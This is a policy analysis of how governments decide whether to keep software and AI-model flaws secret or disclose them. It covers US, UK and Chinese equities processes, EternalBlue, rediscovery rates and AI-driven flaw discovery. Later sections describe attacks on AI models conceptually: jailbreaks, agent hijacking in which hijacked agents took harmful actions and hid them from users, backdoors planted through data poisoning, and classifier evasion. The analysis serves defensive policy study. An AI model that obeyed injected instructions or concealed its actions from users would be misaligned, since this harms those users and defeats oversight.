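The latest public figures, from the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were new submissions and 10 were flaws that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The number that makers then fixed is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

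The law requires the appendix to state how many disclosed flaws are known to have been fixed, according to the text on GovInfo. Congress also receives a classified report with more figures. The public does not learn how many flaws the board reviewed, how many it kept secret or how many bypassed it.

Without those numbers, nobody outside the government can check its claim that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. The board kept about three flaws that year if the 29 new disclosures were 90% of the new submissions, but 29 if they were half. The ten older flaws it released are weak evidence of how many it usually keeps. At three a year, they would be more than three years' worth. The board may have been clearing a backlog, or it may have kept more in the past than the 90% figure suggests.

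The appendix also doesn't explain why the board released the ten flaws. If the board released them because other hackers had started using them, that would be valuable evidence of how often outsiders find flaws the government is keeping secret.

### Whether the process changed in 2025 or 2026

The 2017 charter still appears to be in force, but it is a policy rather than a law, so a president can change it. Intelligence agencies must report certain changes to the congressional intelligence committees, and the text on GovInfo lets them put details in a classified annex. A change could therefore take effect without the public knowing much about it.

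Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zetter that the Trump administration might reverse the default, so that agencies keep flaws secret unless there is a reason to disclose them. In *After the Flood* (September 2026), Healey and Daniel argued that AI is about to produce so many flaws that the process has to change.

The government has instead acted on how companies share and fix flaws. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary scheme for developers to show powerful models to the government before release. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, complained that the order does not address how defenders learn of vulnerabilities. Six weeks after the order, the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating the repair of flaws. Aspen Digital (2026), part of the Aspen Institute think tank, traces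 Gold Eagle to the same order. Experts quoted in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government had overpromised, though the clearinghouse could help organisations decide what to fix first.

Gold Eagle does not decide which flaws intelligence agencies may keep. But any clearinghouse that collects unfixed flaws would be useful to an attacker, so it matters which agencies are allowed to read them, as China's system shows.

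### Britain and China

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published an outline of its own equities process in 2018. As in the United States, the default is to disclose. A panel of technical experts from the intelligence agencies first considers whether anyone can fix the flaw, how much the agencies need it, and how much harm it could do to British users. Cases the panel cannot settle go to an Equity Board. A committee chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), GCHQ's defensive arm, oversees the system.

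Britain gives its defensive agency, the NCSC, more formal influence than the United States gives its own. However, the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the same organisation defends against flaws and exploits them. The American board, by contrast, includes departments with no intelligence role, such as Commerce. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how the British process works, an outside check that the United States lacks.

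The British process has exemptions too, for flaws that an allied government has already reviewed and shared, and for flaws in products that the maker no longer supports. The first exemption avoids repeating work, but it lets a British agency keep a flaw secret based on an ally's judgement of the ally's own interests.

By contrast, a Chinese rule has required companies that sell network products in China to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them since September 2021. Few makers can write and distribute a fix that fast, so the ministry will usually learn of a flaw while it can still be exploited. The rule also restricts publication before a fix exists and forbids researchers from giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

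The best public evidence on where the reports go is *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso. They found that the ministry shares reports with China's national computer emergency team, which shares information about flaws with partners. Those partners include a company that has worked for the PLA and a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

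This is strong evidence that Chinese intelligence can get the reports, but not that it has used them in attacks. Microsoft went further in 2022, attributing a rise in Chinese use of zero-days partly to the new rule. The timing fits, but Chinese hackers were already finding and buying zero-days, and nobody has publicly traced a particular attack to a mandatory report. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026), from the Washington AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the system as a pipeline through which the state receives new flaws and then either reports them to developers or keeps them for attacks.

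The American process starts with flaws that agencies find or buy, but the Chinese rule also collects flaws from people trying to get them fixed. The rule gives honest companies and researchers reason to worry about how their reports will be used. It may also give the state time to exploit a flaw even if the maker fixes it promptly.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is the standard example of a government keeping a software flaw secret and then losing control of it. This NSA tool exploited an error in how Windows shares files over a network. It let an attacker run a program on another computer without a password, so malicious software that used it could spread without anyone clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years.

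In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began leaking top-secret NSA tools, according to Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017). The NSA warned Microsoft about the flaw that one of these tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later.

In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts, some of which had to cancel operations. In June, NotPetya used the same flaw together with other methods. Russian military intelligence had aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, but it spread to shipping, drug and food companies around the world. The White House released the VEP charter that November, as The Washington Times (2017) reported, amid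 growing concern about the government's hoarding of such tools.

The case shows that a flaw in a product as common as Windows can do enormous damage once knowledge of it leaks, and that an agency cannot rely on its own secrecy. People often cite it to argue that agencies should disclose every flaw, but Microsoft had released a fix two months before WannaCry, and the victims either had not installed it or were running old versions of Windows that had not received one. Earlier disclosure would have given users years instead of weeks to update, but it would not have protected those who never do.

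The Shadow Brokers learned of the flaw by obtaining the NSA's own tools, not by rediscovering it, so even a flaw that nobody else could find would have leaked.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rediscovery is the independent finding, by someone else, of a flaw that a state is keeping secret. It reduces the flaw's value, because the maker may now repair it, and it raises the danger, because the finder may be an enemy. If r is the chance that someone else finds a given flaw in one year, the chance that somebody has found it after t years is

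1 − (1 − r)^t

The chance that the flaw stays secret for a year is 1 − r, so the chance that it stays secret for all t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. The chance that it becomes known within t years is therefore 1 − (1 − r)ᵗ.

Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of r. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, estimated 5.7% a year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, estimated 15% to 20%. The 50% in the table is invented for comparison.

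| Chance of rediscovery in a year (r) | Found within five years | Time until others have found half |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 25% | 12 years |
| 20% | 67% | 3 years |
| 50% | 97% | 1 year |

At the RAND rediscovery rate, a government could keep a flaw secret for five years with a three-in-four chance that nobody else would find it. At a rate of 20% a year, somebody else would probably find it within about three years.

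The studies differ mainly because they measured different flaws. Ablon and Bogart had a private collection of about 200 working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break into a system. They checked how many of the underlying flaws had later become public. Skilled people had chosen these flaws for attack, so the collection probably contained relatively few that were easy to find. If a foreign intelligence agency had also found one and kept it secret, the study would have counted it as undiscovered. The true rate could therefore be higher than 5.7%.

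Herr and colleagues counted how often two people reported the same flaw, using more than 4,000 flaws reported to the makers of popular software, including Firefox, Chrome and Android. Their estimate could be too high for a government's stock of flaws, because many researchers search these products with similar tools and are likely to find the same things, and because an ordinary reported bug is often easier to find than one worth keeping as a weapon. It could also be too low, because people usually stop reporting a flaw once the maker has fixed it, which leaves less time for duplicates to appear.

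The RAND rate is probably more accurate for a carefully chosen collection of difficult flaws, and the higher rate for flaws in popular code that many people examine. A board would need to estimate the rate for each flaw rather than use one national average.

The formula also assumes that r is the same for every flaw. Suppose half the flaws in a stock have a 40% chance of rediscovery each year and nobody can find the rest. The average in the first year is 20%, but after five years others have found only 46% of the stock, rather than the 67% that a uniform 20% rate would give, because the easy flaws are found first. The remaining flaws look increasingly safe, which could mislead an agency if a new tool suddenly makes the hard ones easy to find.

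Agencies also lose flaws when software makers rewrite their code, which sometimes removes a flaw by accident. The flaws in the RAND collection lasted about seven years on average, equivalent to losing roughly 13% a year from all causes if the rate were constant. That is more than twice the rediscovery rate, so an agency that considered only rediscovery would overestimate how long its flaws would stay usable.

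### What AI does to the rate

Under coordinated disclosure, a software maker usually gets about 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that this assumes nobody else is likely to find the flaw during the wait. A government that keeps a flaw secret for years relies on that assumption even more.

Different people now often find the same flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports, said that its security list received two or three reports a week around 2024 and five to ten a day by early 2026. In a comment that Willison (2026) republished, Tarreau added that two different people now reported the same bug every day, "something that never happened before". In May, Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained of "enormous duplication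 due to different people finding the same things with the same tools". New Linux documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, adds that several researchers using AI often find the same bug on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing* reported that the documentation also tells people to report such bugs publicly, since a private list cannot keep secret what several people have already found.

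These accounts are good evidence that r has risen for flaws that common AI tools can find. However, they all come from one heavily examined project, and they do not give a new value of r because nobody knows how many flaws the researchers missed.

The largest organised search uses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic language model that finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies the model for defensive work and withheld it from the public. After a month, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Years of searching by people had not removed those flaws from Firefox,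 which was one of the products in the higher rediscovery estimate.

Anthropic also searched open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. The May figures below come from its project update and its public dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) recorded in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The November figures are from Anthropic (2026).

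| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws fixed | 6% | 12% |

The share of flaws fixed doubled, but the number reported without a known fix tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. In May, Anthropic said many fixes were still to come because the 90-day window had only begun. That explains less by November, because even if all 629 fixes had gone to flaws reported by May, at least 60% of those flaws would have had no known fix more than five months later.

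Some of the gap is probably less serious than it looks. Maintainers often fix a flaw without announcing it, and some reports describe bugs too minor to matter. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some of those may be false alarms. Of the flaws that outside security firms reviewed, 94% were real.

Schneier, who co-wrote the higher estimate of r, was suspicious of the data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (June 2026), he found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a fix and criticised Anthropic for withholding details. Anthropic now publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding so that outsiders can later check that the company has not altered or invented the record. This will help verify individual flaws, but most details are still secret.

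The number of fixes is low partly because people still do most of the checking and repairing. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Lbath and colleagues studied more than 300,000 public records of flaws and found that disclosures more than doubled in 2026, while the time from report to fix did not noticeably change.

### Whether keeping flaws still makes sense

AI weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret because it makes rivals more likely to find the same flaw and makes it easier for the agency to find a replacement. A state that can find a new flaw whenever it needs one gives up less by disclosing an old one. IAPS expects individual zero-days to lose strategic value as rivals become more likely to find them. It also expects states with large amounts of computing power to search a particular target's software on demand instead of maintaining a stockpile of flaws.

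The best evidence that defenders can get ahead of attackers comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), an economist's study of the companies that received Mythos. These companies more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology companies, which Anthropic's rules exclude. The chance that attackers were already exploiting one of their flaws when it became public fell by about 70% relative to Chinese companies.

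The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploited fell mainly because the companies disclosed many more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. The model apparently found flaws that attackers had not used, and there is little sign that it removed ones they were already using. It may still have removed flaws that attackers would have found later, and perhaps some that intelligence agencies were using secretly, which public lists of attacks would miss.

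Mosk's comparison also suggests that r now depends on who makes the software. Disclosures by Chinese companies showed no comparable rise. Outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos, shifted from the partners' code to other companies' products. Those who had worked only on the partners' code reported about two and a half times as many flaws in these other products as before. An American agency should therefore expect to lose the use of a flaw in Windows sooner than before, while a flaw in a Chinese company's product may remain usable for longer, at least until Chinese developers have equally good tools.

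The opposing view is that slow repair keeps a flaw useful even after somebody else finds it. The finder has to report it, the maker has to fix it, and the target has to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite research showing that a fix for ordinary office software can take more than six months to reach 90% of a company's machines. Industrial systems are fixed even more slowly. IAPS cites a survey of 150 operators in which only 15% installed fixes at least monthly.

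New code also brings new flaws. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) describes the number of undiscovered flaws in a system, U, with the equation

dU/dt = η − d − χ

where η is the rate at which developers introduce flaws, d is the rate at which people discover them, and χ is the rate at which flaws disappear for other reasons, such as the removal of old code. Faster discovery empties the pool only if η is low. If developers keep adding flaws, an attacker can keep finding fresh ones, and AI will not bring the business of exploiting them to an end.

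Slow repair also makes disclosure risky. Once a fix is public, attackers can study it to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not installed it. IAPS cites a count in which the average time from disclosure to attack fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 20 hours in April 2026, but Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change in the time to attack. The method may explain part of the fall in the first count. It includes only flaws that have already been attacked, so a flaw disclosed in 2026 appears only if the attack came quickly, while one disclosed in 2018 could have been attacked at any point in eight years. The true decline is probably smaller, but a few hours is too short for a hospital that updates its machines every quarter.

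These points show convincingly that a flaw kept secret can remain useful for attack, but they are a much weaker argument for keeping it secret. If repairs take a year and a rival may find the flaw within that year, the country's own users need the warning sooner. The intelligence agency also loses less by disclosing when repair is slow, because careless targets will stay vulnerable for months afterwards. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that attackers in ordinary breaches already rely heavily on publicly known flaws. An agency needs secret flaws mainly for careful targets that install every fix.

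Whether a government should disclose a flaw depends on who uses the software. AI strengthens the case for disclosure when a country's own hospitals, banks and armed forces run it. The case for secrecy is still reasonable when almost all the users are on an opponent's side, since few friendly users would benefit from a repair. This is harder to judge for AI models, because a flaw in one can also exist in others that share no code with it.

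Private companies now make many of these decisions before any government does. By November, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process, partly because the company and its reviewers lacked the capacity to report more. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, observes that Anthropic in practice behaves like a regulator because it sets the terms of disclosure and access. CEPA also mentions reports that the NSA uses Mythos. The VEP would normally cover any new flaws the NSA found with Mythos, but it would cover flaws held by Anthropic only if the government learned of them.

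Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for zero-days, will shorten its disclosure window to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Arghire, 2026, *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*). The American board still reviews the flaws it withholds only once a year, unless it learns of an attack. At the RAND rate, others would find about one in eighteen of these flaws before the first review, or half of them if AI raised the rate to 50%.

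## Why flaws in AI models change the choice between secrecy and disclosure

An equities board can weigh whether to disclose an ordinary software flaw because the maker can usually fix it. The maker corrects a few lines of code, and users install the new version. An AI model rarely has a faulty line to correct, because its mistakes come from weights that training adjusted together. In *Securing AI*, a CSET policy brief, Lohn and Hoffman (2022) argued that disclosure rules written for software would therefore have to change.

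### What a state could keep secret

A state that wants to attack an opponent's AI could be keeping any of three kinds of secret. The first is a *general technique* that works on many models, such as a new way to calculate camouflage. The second is *knowledge of one model* that makes an attack on it reliable, such as a stolen copy of its weights or a pattern tested on a captured drone. The third is a *planted backdoor*, including its trigger and where the state put it.

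There are no public figures on such holdings, so the entries below are estimates based on what researchers know about each kind of attack.

| | General technique | Knowledge of one model | Planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else is exposed | Most users of similar models, including the state's own forces | Users of that model and its close relatives | Anyone who trains on the poisoned data or builds on the model |
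| Chance of rediscovery | High, because many researchers look for techniques | Low for a private model, high for a public one | Low for a rare trigger, higher for a common one |
| How long it stays useful | Often years | Until the opponent retrains or replaces the model | As long as anyone uses the poisoned model or data |
| Whether disclosure leads to a fix | Partly and slowly | Usually for the disclosed pattern, seldom for the underlying weakness | Usually, if the state reveals the trigger and where it planted it |

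An attack technique is often useful only with knowledge of the target. Anyone can look up the fast gradient sign method, but an attacker can't use it against an enemy detector without a copy of the model or a good substitute. A state can therefore gain by keeping its knowledge of a target secret, even when the technique is public.

The chance of rediscovery is hardest to estimate for backdoors. Outsiders who do not know the trigger may still notice that a model treats some users differently. Arghire (2026) reported in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was an American defence contractor. This does not show that anybody planted the behaviour, which could have come from ordinary training data. But a state whose trigger is as common as a nationality or a company name should allow for the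 possibility that somebody will come across it.

### Repairs that only partly work

Lohn and Hoffman's main example was image classifiers. The winning entry in a competition to make these models resist altered images needed extra training on more than a billion images, and its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%. Altered images still fooled it more than half the time.

Cost can also prevent a repair. When OpenAI noticed a bug that affected its language model GPT-3, it decided that fixing it did not justify spending an estimated $4.6 million on retraining. A repair can also create a new weakness. According to Lohn and Hoffman, training a detector to resist patterns that hide a tank may make it easier to trick into detecting tanks that are not there.

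These problems could give governments an excuse for secrecy. Britain's equities process exempts software that is "vulnerable by design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw would not make it secure. Lohn and Hoffman warned that governments could apply similar reasoning to AI models in general, leaving users unaware of the risks.

Later work mostly confirms that complete repairs are rare. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) found little progress in defending against altered images after more than a decade of study. Language models have a similar problem with jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Britain's AI Security Institute found jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of harmful request in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But its experts needed 40 times as long to find one for biological misuse in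 one model as in another released six months earlier. The extra time would stop many amateurs, but probably not an intelligence service.

Armies have more use for *agent hijacking*, also called indirect prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. An attacker could do this to an enemy's decision-support system without typing into it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide this from the user. Contestants succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against every model.

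The number of successes rose almost in proportion to the number of attempts, so the contestants did not seem to be running out of attacks. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so many successes may have been rewordings of the same idea. If a developer blocks one disclosed wording, an attacker can likewise reword the attack.

Developers can nevertheless block attacks they know about. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested a model from the Chinese company Z.ai against 31 publicly available hijacking attacks, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that none worked. The model also held out longer against tailored attacks than other open models did, though not as long as the closed American ones. In earlier work on hijacking, CAISI had warned that new attacks can defeat systems that resist known ones.

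The loss of accuracy that Lohn and Hoffman described is less obvious in recent language models. In the competition, attacks succeeded only 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models at the time. The highest rate was 8.5%, against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also very capable. A capable model can therefore be fairly robust, but comparing companies does not show how much performance each gave up for security, or whether training against one attack made another easier.

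Software repairs can fail too. Heldt, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?*, tested repairs by AI models in five software environments that the models could not have seen in training. After a repair had stopped the original exploit, another exploit succeeded in 92 of 524 further tests, or 18%. The tests were not independent, and the figure is not directly comparable with the failure rate of the image classifiers. Still, the difference between repairing software and repairing AI models is one of degree.

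Neglect also keeps the fix rate low. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. The research organisation FAR.AI reported in *Security Stress Test* that a jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2, already public on social media, worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Testing a new model against a published attack on the old one requires no scientific breakthrough, so today's low fix rate is poor evidence of what developers could achieve.

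### One weakness in several companies' models

Lohn and Hoffman expected some flaws to affect only one user. For example, a phone that adapts to its owner's face might accept a false image that no other phone would. Customisation makes it harder to trace a flaw or design a single fix, but it would also limit the harm from keeping the flaw secret.

Recent work on language models suggests that many weaknesses extend much further. Dziemian and colleagues found general attack strategies that worked in 21 of their 41 scenarios and on models from several companies. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that successful attacks on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. Contestants could adapt a successful attack and try it on another model, so the results may overstate how well attacks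 transfer without adaptation.

Similarity between models helps explain the pattern. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, compared 20 open models from three families. They gave each model 10,000 ordinary prompts and recorded which other prompts it represented as most similar to each one. They measured the similarity of two models by how far these groups of neighbours overlapped:

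m(f, f′) = |G ∩ G′| / |G ∪ G′|

Here G and G′ are the sets of neighbour links in models f and f′. If each model has 100 links and they share 60, there are 140 different links in total, and the similarity is 60/140, or 43%. The researchers then tried 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model. Strong jailbreaks transferred well between all pairs of highly similar models, but also between some dissimilar pairs, so a low score does not guarantee that a model is safe from another model's jailbreaks.

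Angell and colleagues also made models more similar through distillation, training a "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher". They trained three students on the teachers' harmless answers to 52,000 ordinary requests. After this training, jailbreaks designed on the students worked better on the teachers.

That finding matters for relations between the United States and China. In a joint advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other companies of training their models on billions of tokens generated by American models. If distillation has the same effect at that scale, an attack that an American agency develops against a Chinese model may also work on the American model it imitates. The advisory does not discuss this risk, which may be modest, since attacks on weaker models in the competition seldom worked on the most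 robust ones.

A flaw that exists only in a Chinese model can also put Americans at risk. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are already widely used across the American economy. Companies adapt and rename these models, then build them into other products without saying where they came from. This makes it difficult for an equities board to count or warn the users at risk. A company that keeps running its old copy also remains exposed after the developer releases a fixed version.

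### A rule for choosing

A simple rule can show how these facts affect the decision. A state gains by keeping an attack secret if

V × s > N × r × D × φ

V is the value of using the attack, and s is the chance that it still works when the state needs it. N is the number of domestic systems with the same flaw, and r is the chance that a hostile group finds the flaw while the state keeps it secret. D is the damage to each system if that happens, and φ is the fraction of this damage that disclosure would prevent by leading to repairs. Because r covers the whole period of secrecy, it corresponds to the five-year figures for software flaws rather than the yearly rate.

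The following numbers are invented, and put a price on military value only so that the two sides can be compared.

| | General technique | Knowledge of one enemy model |
|---|---|---|
| Value if the attack works (V) | $500 million | $200 million |
| Chance that it works when needed (s) | 60% | 30% |
| **Expected value of keeping it** | **$300 million** | **$60 million** |
| Domestic systems with the flaw (N) | 20,000 | 100 |
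| Chance that a hostile group finds it (r) | 50% | 5% |
| Damage to each system (D) | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Expected harm at home** | **$1,000 million** | **$0.5 million** |
| Harm prevented if φ is 80% | $800 million | $0.4 million |
| Harm prevented if φ is 10% | $100 million | $0.05 million |

If makers and users could fix 80% of the problem, the state should disclose the general technique, because disclosure would prevent $800 million of harm and lose $300 million in military value. If they could fix only 10%, the state should keep the technique secret. Disclosure becomes the better choice once they could fix more than 30%.

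A flaw in one enemy model is worth keeping secret at either fix rate, because hardly any domestic systems share it. Disclosure would be the better choice if the enemy used a popular open model. With 20,000 domestic systems at risk and a 50% chance of rediscovery, disclosure would prevent $100 million of harm even at a 10% fix rate, more than the $60 million the state would gain from secrecy.

A planted backdoor would usually have a high φ, since users who know the trigger can block it and search their data for it. By this rule, a state should disclose a backdoor that has spread to many civilian models. But the state would also have to admit planting the backdoor, and the formula omits the resulting political damage, which would encourage the state to stay silent.

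### Why a low fix rate does not settle the matter

The rule assumes that disclosure destroys the whole military value of an attack. But if nobody can repair a weakness, the opponent can't repair it either, so the attack may still work after the state has revealed it. The state loses only the part of the value that the opponent's repairs remove. If φₑ is the fraction that the opponent would fix and φₕ the fraction fixed at home, the state should keep the attack secret if

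V × s × φₑ > N × r × D × φₕ

When both sides fix the same fraction, that fraction cancels out, and the choice depends on whether V × s is greater than N × r × D. For the general technique, this comparison gives the following results.

| Repairs after disclosure | Military value lost | Harm prevented at home | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides fix 80% | $240 million | $800 million | Disclose |
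| Both sides fix 10% | $30 million | $100 million | Disclose |
| Opponent fixes 80%, home users fix 10% | $240 million | $100 million | Keep secret |

A low fix rate therefore favours secrecy only if the opponent would fix its models much better than civilians at home would. This is plausible, because an army may retrain a detector within weeks, while a hospital has to wait for its supplier. But armies can also be slow to update their models.

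Users can also protect themselves without a repair, for instance by not relying on a model in a dangerous role or by adding a second sensor. Lohn and Hoffman therefore wanted disclosures to reach users and their security staff as well as makers. Suppose a warning about the general technique led users to prevent a quarter of the expected harm, or $250 million, and repairs prevented 10% of the remainder, or $75 million. Together they would prevent $325 million in harm, which exceeds the $300 million in value that would be lost if disclosure made the technique useless against the opponent.

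Disclosure can also raise the fix rate over time, because developers rarely work on a problem they have not heard of. If φ began at 10% and rose by ten percentage points a year, it would average 30% over five years, the level at which the result of the first version of the rule changes. The 40-fold improvement that the British institute measured suggests that determined developers can make progress, though it covered only one type of misuse and two models. Image classifiers have improved much more slowly.

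Publishing a complete attack before anyone has a defence could do more harm than good, because it would help people who would not have found the attack themselves. In that case φ would be negative. Lohn and Hoffman thought this risk was smaller for AI than for software, because attacks on models tended to be unreliable outside the laboratory. They recommended releasing more working examples so that users could test their customised models. Their reasoning still applies to painted patterns, which can fail when the viewing angle or distance changes. It is weaker for hijacking, where an attacker only has to put text where an agent will read it.

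In many cases an attack technique is already in the open literature, and a state gains nothing by refusing to confirm it. The state can keep secret only what it has added, which is often a version of the technique adapted to a specific target. Much of what it can usefully keep secret is therefore likely to be knowledge of one model, which it first has to obtain.

### The incentive to break in early

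In *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, Hoffman (2021) had already explored where the search for this knowledge could lead, imagining states that defend their computer networks with machine learning. To deceive such a defence reliably, an attacker needs to know a specific flaw in how it makes decisions.

The security firm Skylight Cyber showed how this knowledge can help an attacker. Its researchers used public information to work out how an antivirus product from Cylance classified files, and found that the model strongly associated certain strings of characters with harmless files. When they added these strings to 384 malicious files, the product passed 84% of them as safe. Cylance disputed that the trick was universal and said that it fixed the flaw soon after Skylight reported it.

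An opponent's best defences are not sold publicly. Hoffman argued that a state would therefore have to break into the opponent's network, or its supplier's, to steal the model or the training data. It might also sabotage the model during development, when the opponent is less alert. In one experiment that Hoffman cites, researchers tampered with 1% of a model's training data, and the model then missed 97% of malicious files that carried a hidden mark. Theft and sabotage both work best when carried out long before a conflict.

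Defenders have a similar incentive. They cannot train a model to resist every possible deception, so they want to know which ones their opponent has prepared. The easiest way to find out may be to look inside the opponent's network.

Each side would then see even the other's defensive intrusions as a threat. A government that finds an intruder near its model cannot quickly tell whether the intruder was spying or preparing an attack, or whether it found a fatal flaw. The government may respond by breaking into the other side's network. Hoffman draws on Healey and the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that cyber operations can lead to further operations in this way until they cause a crisis.

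The short life of these attacks makes a crisis more dangerous. An attack tailored to one version of a model may fail after the next update, so its owner may be tempted to use it immediately. A defender that discovers a serious flaw it cannot fix in time may also consider striking first. In the decision rule, s falls with every update, so a state that wants to keep s high has to break in repeatedly.

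Hoffman called the argument speculative and a worst case. It assumes that automated defences will work well enough for major powers to depend on them, and that the weaknesses found in research will persist. The incentives also depend on how much safer models become. Attackers who could no longer fool finished models would have more reason to sabotage them during development. If models stayed easy to fool, attackers would have less need to break in early, but defenders would be more anxious to learn the attackers' plans. Slow preparation could help calm a crisis, because a state that needs months to develop an attack cannot retaliate with it at once.

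The argument only partly applies to AI on the battlefield. A hacker can often try again after a failure. If a defence catches 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 500 gets through is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. An army cannot drive 500 differently painted trucks past a drone, so knowing how the drone's AI model works is more valuable to an army than to a hacker. But the army may get that knowledge from a crashed drone without breaking into any network.

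The hijacking competition supports both sides of the argument. Contestants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would first have to gather such details, which creates the incentive to break in that worried Hoffman. But some general strategies worked on several companies' models, and an attacker who has one needs less information about any one target. Shared weaknesses may therefore reduce the incentive to break in while making more civilians vulnerable.

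### Publishing a rival's weaknesses

States sometimes gain more by publicising an opponent's weaknesses than by hiding them. In September 2025 CAISI, a US government body, compared three models from DeepSeek with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents based on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole passwords. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

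CAISI was following President Trump's AI Action Plan, which directs it to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the results showed "why relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Publication can therefore help American companies as well as security, because customers who fear a Chinese model may buy an American one. The decision rule leaves out this benefit of disclosure. It exists only because both countries' models compete for the same customers, and announcing a flaw in a Chinese missile would not increase anyone's sales.

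In July 2026, a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits. The Washington think tank CNAS called for even faster warnings, according to *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), Huxiu's Chinese summary of the CNAS report. It wanted the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release, covering weaknesses to jailbreaks and hijacking.

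These publications are more credible because they do not always favour American companies, as the good results for GLM-5.2 show. But they disclose much less than a typical report to a software maker. CAISI published GLM-5.2's scores and described its method, but kept its hijacking test private and did not release the attacks that its software had tailored to the model. A company can learn from the score that a model is risky, but an attacker cannot learn how to exploit it, and the developer cannot learn exactly what to fix.

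A government could therefore warn its own citizens away from a model and keep the working attack for itself. The warning might strengthen the case for keeping the attack secret. If three-quarters of the 20,000 domestic users in the earlier example responded by switching to a model without the flaw, disclosing the general technique at an 80% fix rate would prevent $200 million of harm instead of $800 million. The $200 million is less than the $300 million the state would gain from secrecy under the first version of the rule.

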